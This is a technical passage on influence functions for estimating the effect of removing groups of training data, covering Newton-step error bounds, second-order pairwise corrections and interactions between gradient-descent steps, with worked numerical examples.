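A good ranking is enough to decide which data source to inspect first, but not to predict how far accuracy would fall without that source or whether the effect would exceed a given limit.

The size of the error also matters in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of some training data without retraining. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that the main methods with provable guarantees estimate the retrained parameters and then add noise to hide the remaining error. The amount of noise depends on the best available bound on that error, so a loose bound makes the final model worse even if the estimate is good.

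Choi and colleagues therefore report Spearman correlation alongside R², computing both over 100 random groups for each held-out example.

### The exception for groups that increase the test loss

Influence did not reliably understate the effect of removing a group when it predicted that the removal would lower test loss. This is because the loss is a convex function of the model's score, and a straight-line extrapolation always lies below a convex curve.

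Suppose a test point has a margin of 0, so its logistic loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the slope of the loss is −0.5. If removing a group lowers the margin by 2, a linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by 1, but it rises by 1.43. If removing a different group raises the margin by 2, the approximation predicts that the loss falls by 1, which is impossible because the loss would become negative. It falls by 0.57.

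Influence also tends to underestimate how far the parameters move. When removal raises the loss, this error and the one from the curvature of the loss both make the estimated change in loss too small. When removal lowers the loss, the two errors have opposite effects, so the estimate can be too large or too small.

One remedy is to use influence only to estimate the new parameters and then compute the test loss at those parameters. This takes more computation for each group, and Koh and colleagues found that it did not help much with self-loss.

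### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arise naturally. The CDR dataset gets its labels from 28 labelling functions, which are rules that either label a text or abstain. Each function gives only positive or only negative labels. If several functions labelled the same text, the researchers gave each function its own copy and divided the text's weight equally among the copies, so removing one function's examples could leave other copies of the same texts in the training set.

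The Spearman correlation between the summed influence of a function's examples and the effect of removing them was 1. A function's influence rose with its coverage, the fraction of texts it labelled, but not with its precision, the fraction of its labels that were correct. Koh and colleagues attribute this at least partly to class balance, because removing a function that supplies many positive labels makes the model worse on positive test examples and better on negative ones. They caution that this is not a causal finding.

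The second study used MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the sentences agree, contradict each other or are neutral. Each of the 380 groups consisted of one crowdworker's examples. The correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text, lower than on the constructed groups. The classifier was weak, with a test accuracy of 50.4% on three classes.

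The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict those examples' influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the data, and had negative influence on the test set. The paper is inconsistent about whether these examples helped the model. Its main text reports that retraining without them made test performance worse, but its appendix describes the worker as lowering performance on many genres.

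### One Newton step

To find out why the sums were too small, Koh and colleagues compared them with the Newton approximation, which Pregibon had applied to logistic regression in 1981. Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a quadratic to its slope and curvature at the current point, then moving to the quadratic's minimum. Here the function is the loss on the remaining data, and the starting point is the original trained model θ̂.

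The total gradient at θ̂, including the penalty, is zero. Taking away the gradients of the group G therefore leaves a gradient of −Σ_G gᵢ. If H is now the Hessian of the summed training loss plus the penalty, and H_G is the part contributed by G, the remaining curvature is H − H_G. The two estimates of the parameter change are

first-order influence: H⁻¹ Σ_G gᵢ

one Newton step: (H − H_G)⁻¹ Σ_G gᵢ

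The Newton step differs from the influence approximation only in accounting for the curvature lost with the group. It therefore requires a new matrix inverse for every group, whereas influence reuses the same one, so people rarely use Newton steps on large models.

The error of summed influence then splits into two parts:

true effect − influence = (true effect − Newton) + (Newton − influence)

Proposition 1 bounds the error of the Newton step, the first bracket, for a group of k examples:

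|true effect − Newton| ≤ N k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³

C_f limits how fast the target can change with the parameters, C_H limits how fast one example's curvature can change, and C_ℓ is the length of the largest single-example gradient. σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty, and λ is the penalty's strength. C_H is zero for a quadratic loss, so the step is exact in linear regression. In the experiments, the step was also very accurate for most of the logistic regression models, though less so on Diabetes. Most of the shortfall in influence was therefore in the second bracket.

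### The error matrix D(w)

Proposition 2 gives a formula for that second bracket. Let w mark which examples are removed, and let M = H^(−1/2) H_G H^(−1/2). The eigenvalues of M are the group's shares of the total curvature in different directions, just as the eigenvalues of H_GG were the group's shares of the data in linear regression. The error matrix is

D(w) = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

and the gap between Newton and influence is

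∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H^(−1/2) D(w) H^(−1/2) Σ_G gᵢ + ½ Δᵀ ∇²f(θ̂) Δ + a third-order remainder

where Δ is the Newton step. The ½ Δᵀ ∇²f(θ̂) Δ term comes from the curvature of the target function. It is never negative for a convex test loss, which is the exception described above, and it is zero for a linear score.

If the removed group has a share s in some direction, D(w) has an eigenvalue of s/(1 − s) there, so the Newton step moves the parameters 1/(1 − s) times as far in that direction as influence does. The same factor applied to held-out residuals in linear regression.

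The penalty acts like data that cannot be removed. If σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty, no group's share can exceed σ_max/(σ_max + λ), and no eigenvalue of D(w) can exceed σ_max/λ. A stronger penalty therefore makes influence estimates more accurate. Koh and colleagues retrained models on four datasets with a range of penalties and found that the correlation between predicted and actual effects generally rose with λ.

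### Where influence is sure to be too small

Proposition 3 covers self-loss. The gradient of this target is Σ_G gᵢ, the same vector that drives the parameter change, so every term in the correction is a square or a sum of squares with non-negative weights. Up to the third-order remainder, the Newton estimate lies between the influence and

(1 + 3σ_max/(2λ) + σ_max²/(2λ²)) × influence

Koh and colleagues call this a cone constraint because it confines the points on a plot of predicted against actual effects to a cone between two lines. The constraint also explains why influence gave estimates that were too low when statisticians used it to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures the error on each example after training on all the others.

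Proposition 4 covers the removal of k identical copies of one point, with the model's linear score on a test point as the target. The loss must depend only on the margin, as it does in two-class logistic regression. If φ″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, then

Newton = influence / (1 − k φ″ xᵀH⁻¹x)

For logistic regression, φ″ is ŷ(1 − ŷ), so φ″xᵀH⁻¹x is the generalised leverage h of one copy, and the factor is 1/(1 − kh). With k = 1, this is the correction that rescaled influence functions apply to each example. For larger k, the leverages of the copies add in the denominator, as they did for identical points in linear regression. The factor lies between 1 and 1 + σ_max/λ.

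### Two counterexamples

Proposition 4 guarantees that influence is too small for copies of one point, but not that it ranks groups of copies correctly. Suppose the copies of point A hold 90% of the curvature in their direction and have a summed influence of 1, while the copies of point B hold 10% in another direction and have a summed influence of 2. The Newton estimate is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for A and 2/(1 − 0.1) = 2.2 for B, so A ranks above B by the Newton estimate but below it by influence.

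Koh and colleagues built a dataset around this effect. It has two features, and each axis has one repeated point from each class. They varied the points' distances from the origin to control how fast the factor grew as they removed more copies. Because the axes are perpendicular, they could make the factor grow quickly along one and slowly along the other. The plot of influence against the Newton estimate then splits into two lines, and a low influence no longer implies a low effect.

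If a group contains points in both directions, the summed influence can even have the wrong sign. For example, suppose a group has the same shares of 90% and 10%, and its influence on a test score is +1 through the first direction and −2 through the second. The summed influence is −1, but the Newton step multiplies the two parts by 10 and 1.11, which gives 10 − 2.2 = +7.8. The signs can differ because the Newton step scales each direction by a different factor and so points a different way from the influence estimate.

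For the experimental version, Koh and colleagues drew 60 examples from each of two overlapping Gaussian distributions with 60 features. For every pair of training points, they computed the influence and Newton estimates of the parameter change, and they kept the 120 pairs with the largest angle between the two. They then solved for a test point on which the two estimates would be roughly uncorrelated. On some of these pairs, the estimates had opposite signs. Because they chose the pairs and the test point to produce this failure, the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

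### Why the bounds allow much worse than the experiments found

The bounds depend on σ_max/λ, which is large in practice. If λ/N is 0.001, as it was for Enron and MNIST, and σ_max/N is 0.1, the ratio is 100. Proposition 4 then allows the effect of removing copies of a point to be up to 101 times its influence, and Proposition 3 allows a factor of up to 5,151 for self-loss. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the measured effects fell along a tight curve inside the very wide cone allowed by the bounds.

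These limits are reached only when a group accounts for nearly all the curvature in the model's strongest direction. A random quarter of a large dataset accounts for roughly a quarter of the curvature in every direction, so the factor is about 1.33 in all of them. A coherent group's share varies more between directions, but some variation need not change how groups rank. If every group's effect is between one and two times its influence, two groups can swap places only when their influences are within a factor of two. When groups range from 0.25% to 25% of the data, most pairs probably differ in influence by much more than that.

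Another problem with the older type of theoretical bound on the Newton step's error is that it grows with more data, although the actual error shrinks. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the penalty that gives the best predictions gets weaker, relative to the data, as the dataset grows, with λ/N roughly proportional to p/N for p features. Substituting this into the bound, which has λ³ in the denominator, gives about k²N/p², ignoring constants. With p = 100 features and k = 10 removed examples, the bound is 100 at N = 10,000 and 10,000 at N = 1,000,000.

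The older proofs also needed a lower bound on the curvature over all possible parameters. In logistic regression, ŷ(1 − ŷ) falls towards zero exponentially as the coefficients grow, so only the penalty can guarantee such a bound. Rubinstein and Hopkins replaced this with conditions that concern the loss only along the Newton step and around the point where it lands. If the curvature of the remaining loss hardly changes along the step, the gradient at the landing point is small. If the loss also curves upwards strongly enough around that point, a minimum must be close by, and for a convex loss that minimum is the retrained model.

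They also compared influence with the Newton step in the Gaussian setting they used for the doubly rescaled estimate, with k and p far below √N. For random groups, the distance between the influence and Newton estimates is about √(p/k) + √(k/p) times the error of the Newton step, up to logarithmic factors. With p = 400 features and k = 4 removed examples, this factor is about 10. For the worst possible group of each size, the Newton step is also much more accurate than influence when k is far below p. When k is far above p, both the Newton error and the distance between the two estimates are about k²/N², so the theory no longer implies that the Newton step is clearly more accurate.

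These results explain why the Newton step can be more accurate than influence, but they do not cover most of the 2019 experiments. For Diabetes, √N is about 141, while the groups contained 50 to 5,000 examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the rates for random groups to hold outside their assumptions, with minor changes.

### Later tests on convex models

The most direct replication is Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiment on rescaled influence functions, which reused Dogfish and Enron. The cat-versus-dog images, on which influence failed to rank the groups, matter most here because nobody had designed that dataset as a counterexample. One would expect this failure if the correction factors differ between types of group.

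First-order influence estimates also become inaccurate when more than a quarter of the training data is removed. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) tested logistic regression on synthetic data and MNIST. On the synthetic data, first-order influence was far from the true effect when the removed group contained 60% of the examples. For smaller random groups, adding second-order terms improved the correlation with the true effect only slightly. Removing examples from a single class changed the model more than removing a random group, even when the single-class group was fairly small. Heo and colleagues attribute the additive sum's shortfall on groups of similar examples to the pairwise terms it leaves out.

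Influence can also underestimate the effect of removing a single example, however large the dataset. *Newfluence* (2025) analyses generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. In that case, an example's leverage hᵢ doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows, and its influence is roughly 1 − hᵢ times the true effect.

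*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) concludes that a single Newton step is not accurate enough for certified unlearning in high dimensions, even when only one example is removed, because the error in the parameters shrinks no faster than 1/√N. Certified unlearning is a stricter test than the one in the 2019 experiments, since a small parameter error can be too large to hide with noise and still hardly affect a test prediction.

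Koh and colleagues ended by asking why predicted and actual effects correlate so well on real data, how much this depends on the model, datasets and groups, and whether it also holds for neural networks. For groups whose members barely interact, the correlation arises because correction factors are similar across examples. For coherent groups, the factor depends on the group's share of the curvature in each direction, and no general account yet explains why real groups should have similar factors. The newer bounds do not settle this, because they limit only the length of the parameter error, and the ranking of groups on a test point also depends on the error's direction. For non-convex losses, the local theorem guarantees only that some minimum lies near the Newton step, and retraining may reach a different one.

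## Second-order influence estimates with pairwise terms

For logistic regression, the Newton step corrects most of the underestimate from summing influences, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group. Second-order estimates are a compromise that takes less computation. They reuse the inverse computed on the full data and add a correction with a term for each pair of removed examples. Two research groups have derived such corrections, each from a different part of the same expansion.

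### Curvature of the target and curvature of the path

A second-order expansion adds a quadratic term to each of the two linear approximations used in first-order influence, one for the path of the parameters and one for the target function.

The ten numbers from the earlier example sum to 0, two of them are 9s, and the model is their mean. The target function is f = ½(mean − 5)², half the squared error on a held-out value of 5. With all ten numbers, the mean is 0 and f is 12.5. Without the 9s, the mean is −2.25 and f is 26.28, so the group removal effect is 13.78.

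| Estimate for removing both 9s | Value |
|---|---|
| First-order influence | 9.0 |
| With the curvature of the target added | 10.62 |
| With the curvature of the path added as well | 12.42 |
| True effect | 13.78 |

First-order influence predicts that the mean shifts by −1.8. The slope of f at a mean of 0 is −5, so the estimate is 9.0. But f gets steeper as the mean falls, which adds ½ × 1.8² = 1.62. The mean also falls faster as the 9s lose weight. If both 9s have weight 1 − t, the mean is −18t/(10 − 2t), which expands to −1.8t − 0.36t² − …. At t = 1, the t² term shifts the mean by a further −0.36, which adds −5 × −0.36 = 1.8. Third-order and higher terms account for the remaining 1.36.

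Only part of each correction comes from the interaction between the two 9s. Removing a single 9 lowers the mean to −1 and changes f by 5.5, so the two leave-one-out effects sum to 11 and the interaction is 2.78. The second-order expansion estimates 5.36 for each single removal and 1.71 for the interaction, of which 0.81 comes from the target and 0.90 from the path. It therefore recovers about 60% of the interaction, while first-order influence recovers none.

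For a general model, let H again be the Hessian of the average training loss, and let H_G be the sum of the Hessians of the group's individual losses. Write δ for the first-order parameter shift, (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ_G gᵢ. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition twice along the path gives

removal effect ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ + ∇fᵀH⁻¹[(1/N) H_G δ − ½ T(δ, δ)]

Here H_f is the Hessian of the target function, and T(δ, δ) is the third derivative of the average training loss applied twice to δ. The ½ δᵀH_f δ term accounts for the curvature of the target function, and the later terms account for the curvature of the path. Since δ and H_G are both sums over the group, each correction expands into a sum over pairs of group members.

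### Two parts of the path term

The path bends for two reasons. Removing examples takes their curvature out of the loss, so the parameters move further, and H_G accounts for this. The curvature of every remaining example can also change as the parameters move, which T captures.

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) derives both parts and gives a recursive procedure for terms of any order, in order to approximate cross-validation and the bootstrap, which refit a model many times on reweighted data. The expansion requires an invertible Hessian and fitted parameters that vary smoothly with the weights. Bounding the error of a second-order estimate requires a third derivative of the parameters with respect to the weights.

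Statisticians and machine-learning researchers often drop T, the third-derivative term. This is harmless for squared error, where T is zero, but for classifiers T can be the larger part of the second-order correction. For example, a logistic regression with only an intercept, fitted to 80 positive and 20 negative labels, has an intercept of ln 4 = 1.39. Removing ten of the negative labels raises it to ln 8 = 2.08, a change of 0.69. The first-order estimate of this change is 0.50. The lost curvature adds 0.05, and T adds 0.075 because the curvature ŷ(1 − ŷ) shrinks as the predicted probability rises from 0.8 towards 1.

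Rubinstein and Hopkins proved error rates for random groups that allow a more general comparison. A Newton step accounts fully for the lost curvature, so its remaining error comes from the curvature changing with the parameters. Under their rates, this error is small relative to the gap between influence and the Newton step when the number of removed examples and the number of features are very different, so dropping T is safest in that case. When the two numbers are similar, the omitted part may be about as large as the part that is kept.

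### A correction for the path

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, ICML 2020) keeps the path term but drops T, because T is zero for a quadratic loss and the paper's experiments suggested it was small for the usual classification loss. The paper also treats the target function as linear.

They also withdrew weight differently. As the group's weight falls, they raise the weight of the other examples so that the total stays constant. Both routes end at the same retrained model, because multiplying all the remaining losses by one constant doesn't move their minimum. A truncated series does depend on the route, however. If p now stands for the fraction of examples removed, their estimate of the parameter shift is

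[(1 − 2p)/(1 − p)²] δ + [1/(1 − p)²] (1/N) H⁻¹ H_G δ

For any fixed group size, the part with δ alone is a sum over the group's members. The part with H_G contains, for every ordered pair of members, the product of the curvature of one member's loss and the parameter shift due to the other.

Let s be the group's share of the total curvature in a given direction. For a quadratic loss, the true shift in that direction is δ/(1 − s). The new weighting scheme multiplies the first-order shift by 1/(1 − p), the same factor N/(N − k) that the doubly rescaled estimate uses. The second-order correction adds (s − p)/(1 − p)² to this factor. This term is positive where the group has a larger share of the curvature than of the examples, and zero where the two shares are equal.

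On the ten numbers, both shares are 0.2, so the rescaled first-order shift equals the true shift of −2.25 and the correction is zero. With f = ½(mean − 5)², the estimate is 5 × 2.25 = 11.25. Its error of 2.53 comes entirely from the curvature of the target. In the intercept example, the examples have the same curvature, so the correction is again zero, and the estimate is 0.56 against a true change of 0.69.

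One correction term can't capture the effect of removing a very coherent group. Since s is at most 1 in a convex model, the estimate never exceeds 2/(1 − p) times δ in any direction, whereas the true factor has no limit. In the earlier example, influence puts two groups in the wrong order when their influences are 1 and 2 and their curvature shares are 90% and 10%. If each group holds 10% of the examples, the Newton estimates are 10 and 2.2, while the second-order estimates are 2.10 and 2.22, which are nearly equal but still in the wrong order.

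### Tests on logistic regression and a small neural network

Basu and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining by Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line and ignores their scale. Most tests used logistic regression on MNIST, with the loss on a misclassified test image as the target. For each group size, they removed 500 groups and repeated the experiment ten times. Each correlation covers groups of a single size, so the factor 1/(1 − p) can't affect it, and any improvement must come from the pairwise part.

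For random groups, the improvement was large only at group sizes that few applications would involve. It was almost always above 40% when more than 36% of the data was removed, and it exceeded 55% when half was removed. On the much smaller Iris dataset of flower measurements, the improvement was also larger when more than a third of the examples were removed.

The coherent groups are more relevant to practical questions. Each contained between 100 and 3,500 examples of one digit, and the second-order estimate improved the correlation by at least 15% at every size. This fits the formula, since examples of one digit probably account for a much larger share of the curvature in some directions than of the data.

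The method did much worse on a neural network with two hidden layers, also trained on MNIST. The researchers removed between 10% and 50% of the training set and added 0.01 to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it usable. First-order and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the true effects. The pairwise term helped only marginally. Basu and colleagues suggested that removing a large group changes a deep network's parameters too much for a local approximation to be accurate. Differences between training runs also lower these correlations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the poor result is due to the expansion.

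### A correction for the target

Heo and colleagues made the opposite choice in 2026. They kept the straight-line estimate of the parameter shift and expanded the target function to second order:

removal effect ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ

If uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ, then δ is the sum of the group's uᵢ divided by N, and the correction becomes (1/2N²) Σ κ(a, b), summed over all ordered pairs in the group, including each example paired with itself. The pairwise score is

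κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_f u_b

The pairwise term is the inner product of two examples' parameter shifts, weighted by how sharply the target curves in each direction. It is large when the two removals shift the parameters the same way along a direction in which the target curves sharply.

The correction splits into a self part, (1/2N²) Σ κ(a, a), and a cross part, (1/N²) Σ κ(a, b) over distinct unordered pairs. The self part applies even when only one example is removed, so it corrects individual estimates. The cross part is the interaction that the estimator predicts. For the two 9s, each uᵢ is −9 and H_f is 1, so κ is 81 for every pairing. The self and cross parts are then 0.81 each, which gives the 1.62 in the example above.

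When the target is a loss, a positive κ between two examples means they are redundant. Removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate estimates, and adding both lowers it by less. The correction has the same sign in both cases because reversing both shifts leaves their product unchanged.

### Redundant and complementary pairs in classification

In two-class logistic regression, κ has a simple form that separates redundant pairs from complementary ones. Let y be 0 or 1 and ŷ the predicted probability of class 1. The gradient of one example's loss is (ŷ − y)x, so

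κ(a, b) = (ŷ_a − y_a)(ŷ_b − y_b) · x_aᵀ M x_b, with M = H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹

The difference ŷ − y is negative for class 1 and positive for class 0, so the product of the two differences is positive for examples of the same class and negative for examples of different classes. The factor x_aᵀMx_b measures how similar the two examples' features are. For a convex test loss, two similar examples of the same class are redundant, and two similar examples of different classes have a negative κ, as complementary examples do.

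The size of κ depends on how well the model fits the examples. Suppose two examples have identical features, with x_aᵀMx_b = 1, and both belong to class 1. If the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 for both, κ is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the probability is 0.95, κ is 0.0025. If the probability is 0.6 but one of the examples belongs to class 0, κ is −0.24. Near-duplicates that the model classifies correctly with high confidence therefore have almost no estimated interaction.

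That last property is a weakness for exact copies, because their interaction in the Newton approximation also comes from their shared leverage, and κ has no term for that leverage. κ depends on the size of the two shifts measured on the full dataset, where each copy reduces the other's residual.

The factorisation carries over to neural networks if the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters replaces the feature vector. With C classes, an error vector, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, replaces ŷ − y. Suppose the model gives each example a probability of 1 − q for its true class and spreads q evenly over the others. The inner product of two error vectors is then q²C/(C − 1) for examples of the same class and −q²C/(C − 1)² for examples of different classes. With ten classes and q = 0.3, these are 0.1 and −0.011. For equally similar examples, redundancy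 within a class should therefore be about nine times as strong as the opposite interaction between classes.

Heo and colleagues tested whether κ follows this pattern by averaging it over pairs of classes on three image datasets, using models from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. The average was highest for pairs within one class and lowest for visually similar examples from different classes. The test involved no retraining, so it checks the score's behaviour but not its accuracy.

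For a neural network, the target can also curve downwards in some directions. When the shifts of two examples line up along such a direction, that direction contributes negatively to κ, so the rule about classes is only a tendency for neural networks.

### Removing groups of similar examples

The accuracy test used six combinations of dataset and model:

- logistic regression on MNIST
- a network with two hidden layers on MNIST
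- the same kind of network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images
- the same kind of network on Concrete, where the task is to predict the strength of concrete
- the same kind of network on Parkinsons, where the task is to predict disease severity from speech
- ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes

For each combination, Heo and colleagues picked 50 training examples at random and grouped each with the examples for which the trained model gave the most similar output. Each group had 400 examples, or 100 on the small Concrete dataset. They chose these groups because existing estimators were known to fail on them. They then retrained the model without each group and used rank correlation to compare the true change in average test loss with the estimate.

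First-order influence ranked the groups well on MNIST, but its rank correlation was near zero on the harder combinations. Adding the target correction gave the highest correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than first-order influence. TRAK and TracIn, which also add up individual scores, did about as well as first-order influence.

Differences in group size probably raised the correlations in the 2019 experiments on logistic regression, but they can't here, because all the groups in a combination have the same size. Each correlation is estimated from only 50 groups, though, so its standard error is about 0.14 if the true correlation is near zero. Chance could easily produce a gain of 0.1, but is very unlikely to produce one as large as the largest gain.

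The choice of target probably explains much of the improvement. A trained model is at a minimum of the training loss, where the average loss on similar test data is usually also close to its minimum, so the gradient ∇f of that average loss is small. First-order influence and the path correction are both multiplied by ∇f, but the target correction is not, so it can dominate even when removing a group moves the parameters only slightly. The loss on one misclassified image, which Basu and colleagues used, normally has a large gradient, which makes the path correction more important. Each method was therefore tested on a target that favoured it.

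### Each correction can vanish when the other matters

The ten numbers show the effect of the target. In this table, the target correction is Heo and colleagues' estimate, the rescaled path correction is Basu and colleagues' estimate, and the last estimate is the full second-order expansion without rescaling.

| Target function | First-order | Target correction | Rescaled path correction | Full second-order | True effect |
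|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2.25 | −2.16 | −2.25 |
| ½(mean − 5)² | 9.0 | 10.62 | 11.25 | 12.42 | 13.78 |
| ½ mean² | 0 | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 | 2.53 |

When the target is linear in the parameters, H_f is zero, so the target correction disappears and the estimate becomes the ordinary sum of influences. This sum predicts no interaction, but the true effect may not be additive, as the mean of the ten numbers shows. Linear targets are common and include the predictions of a linear regression and the scores of a logistic regression.

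When the target's gradient is zero, as in the last row, the path correction is also zero, no matter how far the removal moves the parameters. Combining the rescaled shift with the target's curvature would give the exact answer in all three rows, but only because every number in the dataset contributes the same curvature.

The two identical points from the regression example are a harder test. They account for 80% of the sum of squared feature values, and removing both lowers the slope from 4 to 0. The target correction leaves the estimated fall in the slope at the first-order value of 0.8, and the rescaled path correction raises it to 1.75. If the target is half the squared error on a held-out copy of the two points, the true effect is 12. The target correction gives 1.12, the rescaled path correction gives 1.75, and the rescaled shift combined with the curvature of the target gives 3.28.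 All three second-order estimates have the right sign but miss most of the effect. For groups this dominant, calculating a Newton step and evaluating the target at the new parameters is better.

### Why the path expansion can fail in neural networks

Heo and colleagues left out the path term because they consider the expansion of the retrained parameters ill-conditioned in non-convex models, meaning small errors in its inputs can cause large errors in its output.

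In a convex model, a group's share s of the curvature lies between 0 and 1, and for a quadratic loss the terms of the expansion add up as 1 + s + s² + …. In a non-convex model, the share can exceed 1 because the other examples can have negative curvature. Suppose a group contributes a curvature of 3 in some direction and all the other data contribute −2. The total is 1, so the full model can be at a minimum, but the group's share is 3. The second-order and third-order estimates are then 4 and 13 times the first-order estimate. After removal, the remaining loss curves downwards in that direction, so training will settle at some other minimum that an expansion around the original one can't locate.

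A damped Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative curvature, which prevents this failure. But for large models, the matrix's inverse also has to be approximated, and the approximation may not match the group's curvature. Heo and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and factorises its curvature into small matrices. If the approximate inverse is too large in a direction where the group has a lot of curvature, the estimated share can exceed 1 even though the true share doesn't.

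Their experiments support the concern but don't establish the exact cause. When they added the path correction to first-order influence, its accuracy was unstable across the six combinations. Adding it to their own estimator either barely changed the correlation or reduced it substantially. They also varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 for the two-hidden-layer networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Results with the target correction stayed almost constant, while those with the path correction were less stable and got worse at higher damping on MNIST. Except for logistic regression, where they inverted the Hessian exactly, these tests can't distinguish a bad expansion from a bad approximate inverse.

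The target correction has these problems too. It uses the first-order shift δ, so any error in the inverse enters it twice. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator inherits the error of the Hessian approximation. The correction can't fix the length or direction of δ, and when removal changes the parameters much more than δ predicts, the quadratic term is also too small.

Both methods also assume that training stops at a minimum. Second-order terms arise within individual gradient steps too, where that assumption isn't needed.

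### The cost of the corrections

Besides reusing the original inverse, second-order corrections only multiply vectors by Hessians, which never requires writing out a full Hessian matrix.

Basu and colleagues compute the path correction by solving for H⁻¹Σ_G gᵢ with conjugate gradients, an iterative method. They then multiply the result by the group's Hessian and apply conjugate gradients again. On MNIST, with up to 20% of the data removed, this took 28.2 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 seconds for first-order influence. If many groups share one target, computing H⁻¹∇f once replaces the second solve for every group. Each group still requires multiplying its Hessian by a new vector.

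The full expansion of Giordano and colleagues also requires factorising the Hessian once, after which each new set of weights requires only products of derivatives and vectors. The third derivative adds another such product, which automatic differentiation can calculate without storing the full array of third derivatives. Factorising the Hessian is feasible for regressions with thousands of parameters, but not for large neural networks.

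The target correction needs no second solve. Once the shifts uᵢ are available, the group's correction requires one product of H_f with their sum. The shifts account for most of the computation and storage, and first-order influence already requires most of that work. Heo and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with about 270,000 candidate training examples and gradients projected into a much smaller space. Extracting the gradients took 22 GPU-hours and fine-tuning a preliminary model took 9.2, and additive influence needs both steps. The remaining steps, including all the pairwise terms, took 0.07 GPU-hours per task and produced better training sets than additive influence on most of the tasks they tested.

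## Interactions that arise during gradient descent

Neural network training takes a finite number of gradient steps and often stops well before the minimum that influence estimates assume. These steps also interact, because each one changes the parameters at which the next example's gradient is computed.

### Two successive steps

Stochastic gradient descent works through the training examples in small batches. At each step it computes the gradient of the batch's loss, multiplies it by a small learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameters. Suppose each batch holds one example, with A first and B second. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of their losses at the starting point θ₀, and let H_B be the Hessian of B's loss.

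The step on A moves the parameters by −ηg_A. At the new position, B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The step on B moves the parameters by −η times that gradient, so the run ends at

θ(both) ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Training on A alone ends at θ₀ − ηg_A, training on B alone ends at θ₀ − ηg_B, and training on neither leaves θ₀. The second difference of these four outcomes is

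interaction ≈ η²H_B g_A

If the target function f is curved, its value gets a further interaction of about η²g_AᵀH_f g_B, where H_f is the Hessian of f.

For example, suppose a single parameter θ starts at 0, examples A and B both have the loss ½(θ − 1)², and the learning rate is 0.5. A step on either example alone moves θ from 0 to 0.5, so the separate moves add up to 1.0. When both examples are used, the step on A moves θ to 0.5, and the step on B then halves the remaining distance to 1, moving θ to 0.75. The interaction is 0.75 − 1.0 = −0.25. The formula gives the same value, 0.5² × 1 × (−1), and is exact here because the losses are quadratic.

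The interaction depends on the order of the steps, and is η²H_A g_B if B comes first. Suppose we replace B's loss with −θ, which has the same gradient at 0 but no curvature. Training on A and then B moves the parameter to 0.5 and then to 1.0, with no interaction. Training on B and then A moves it to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and the interaction is −0.25 again.

More passes over the data make the interaction larger. With the original two examples, it grows as follows:

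| Passes | A alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.56 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.94 |

After many passes, either example alone brings the parameter almost to 1, so the pair is almost perfectly redundant.

A small learning rate does not necessarily make interactions negligible, because training with smaller steps usually takes more steps. If A and B each take n steps, there are n² pairs of steps, and each pair contributes a term of size η². The total therefore stays about the same if η is cut and n is raised in proportion. In the example, the interaction would still be −0.15 with infinitely many tiny steps that cover the same total distance as one pass.

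### Credit for a step and the effect of a removal

In the one-pass run, A moved the parameter by 0.5 and B moved it by 0.25. These numbers are not the effects of removing the examples:

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement at the example's own step | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Movement lost by removing that example alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Movement lost by removing both | | | 0.75 |

The step on B multiplies any earlier displacement by 1 − ηH_B, which is 0.5 here, so only half of A's movement remains at the end of the run, and removing A has an effect of only 0.25. Removing B as well removes the step that shrinks A's contribution. In a longer run, each later step multiplies the displacement by the matrix I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of that step's batch. Two examples interact because removing the later one changes this matrix.

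The per-step credits always add up to the total movement, but they overstate the effect of removing A alone by a factor of two. The leave-one-out effects are correct for single removals, but their sum understates the effect of removing both examples. TracIn-Ideal credits each example with the drop in test loss at the steps that used it. *Simfluence* points out that this gives most of the credit for redundant examples to whichever came first.

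### Interactions within one batch

Dividing credit among examples at each training step can account for some interactions. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) does this separately for every gradient step. For step t, the outcome of a subset S of the batch is the change in validation loss if only the examples in S contribute to the update. Each example gets its Shapley value for that step, and its final score is the sum of these values over all steps.

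Computing a Shapley value normally requires the outcome of every subset. Wang and colleagues avoid this by expanding the validation loss to second order around the current parameters. With g_val and H_val for its gradient and Hessian, the score of example z at one step has a closed form:

−η g_valᵀg_z + (η²/2) g_zᵀH_val Σ_batch g_j

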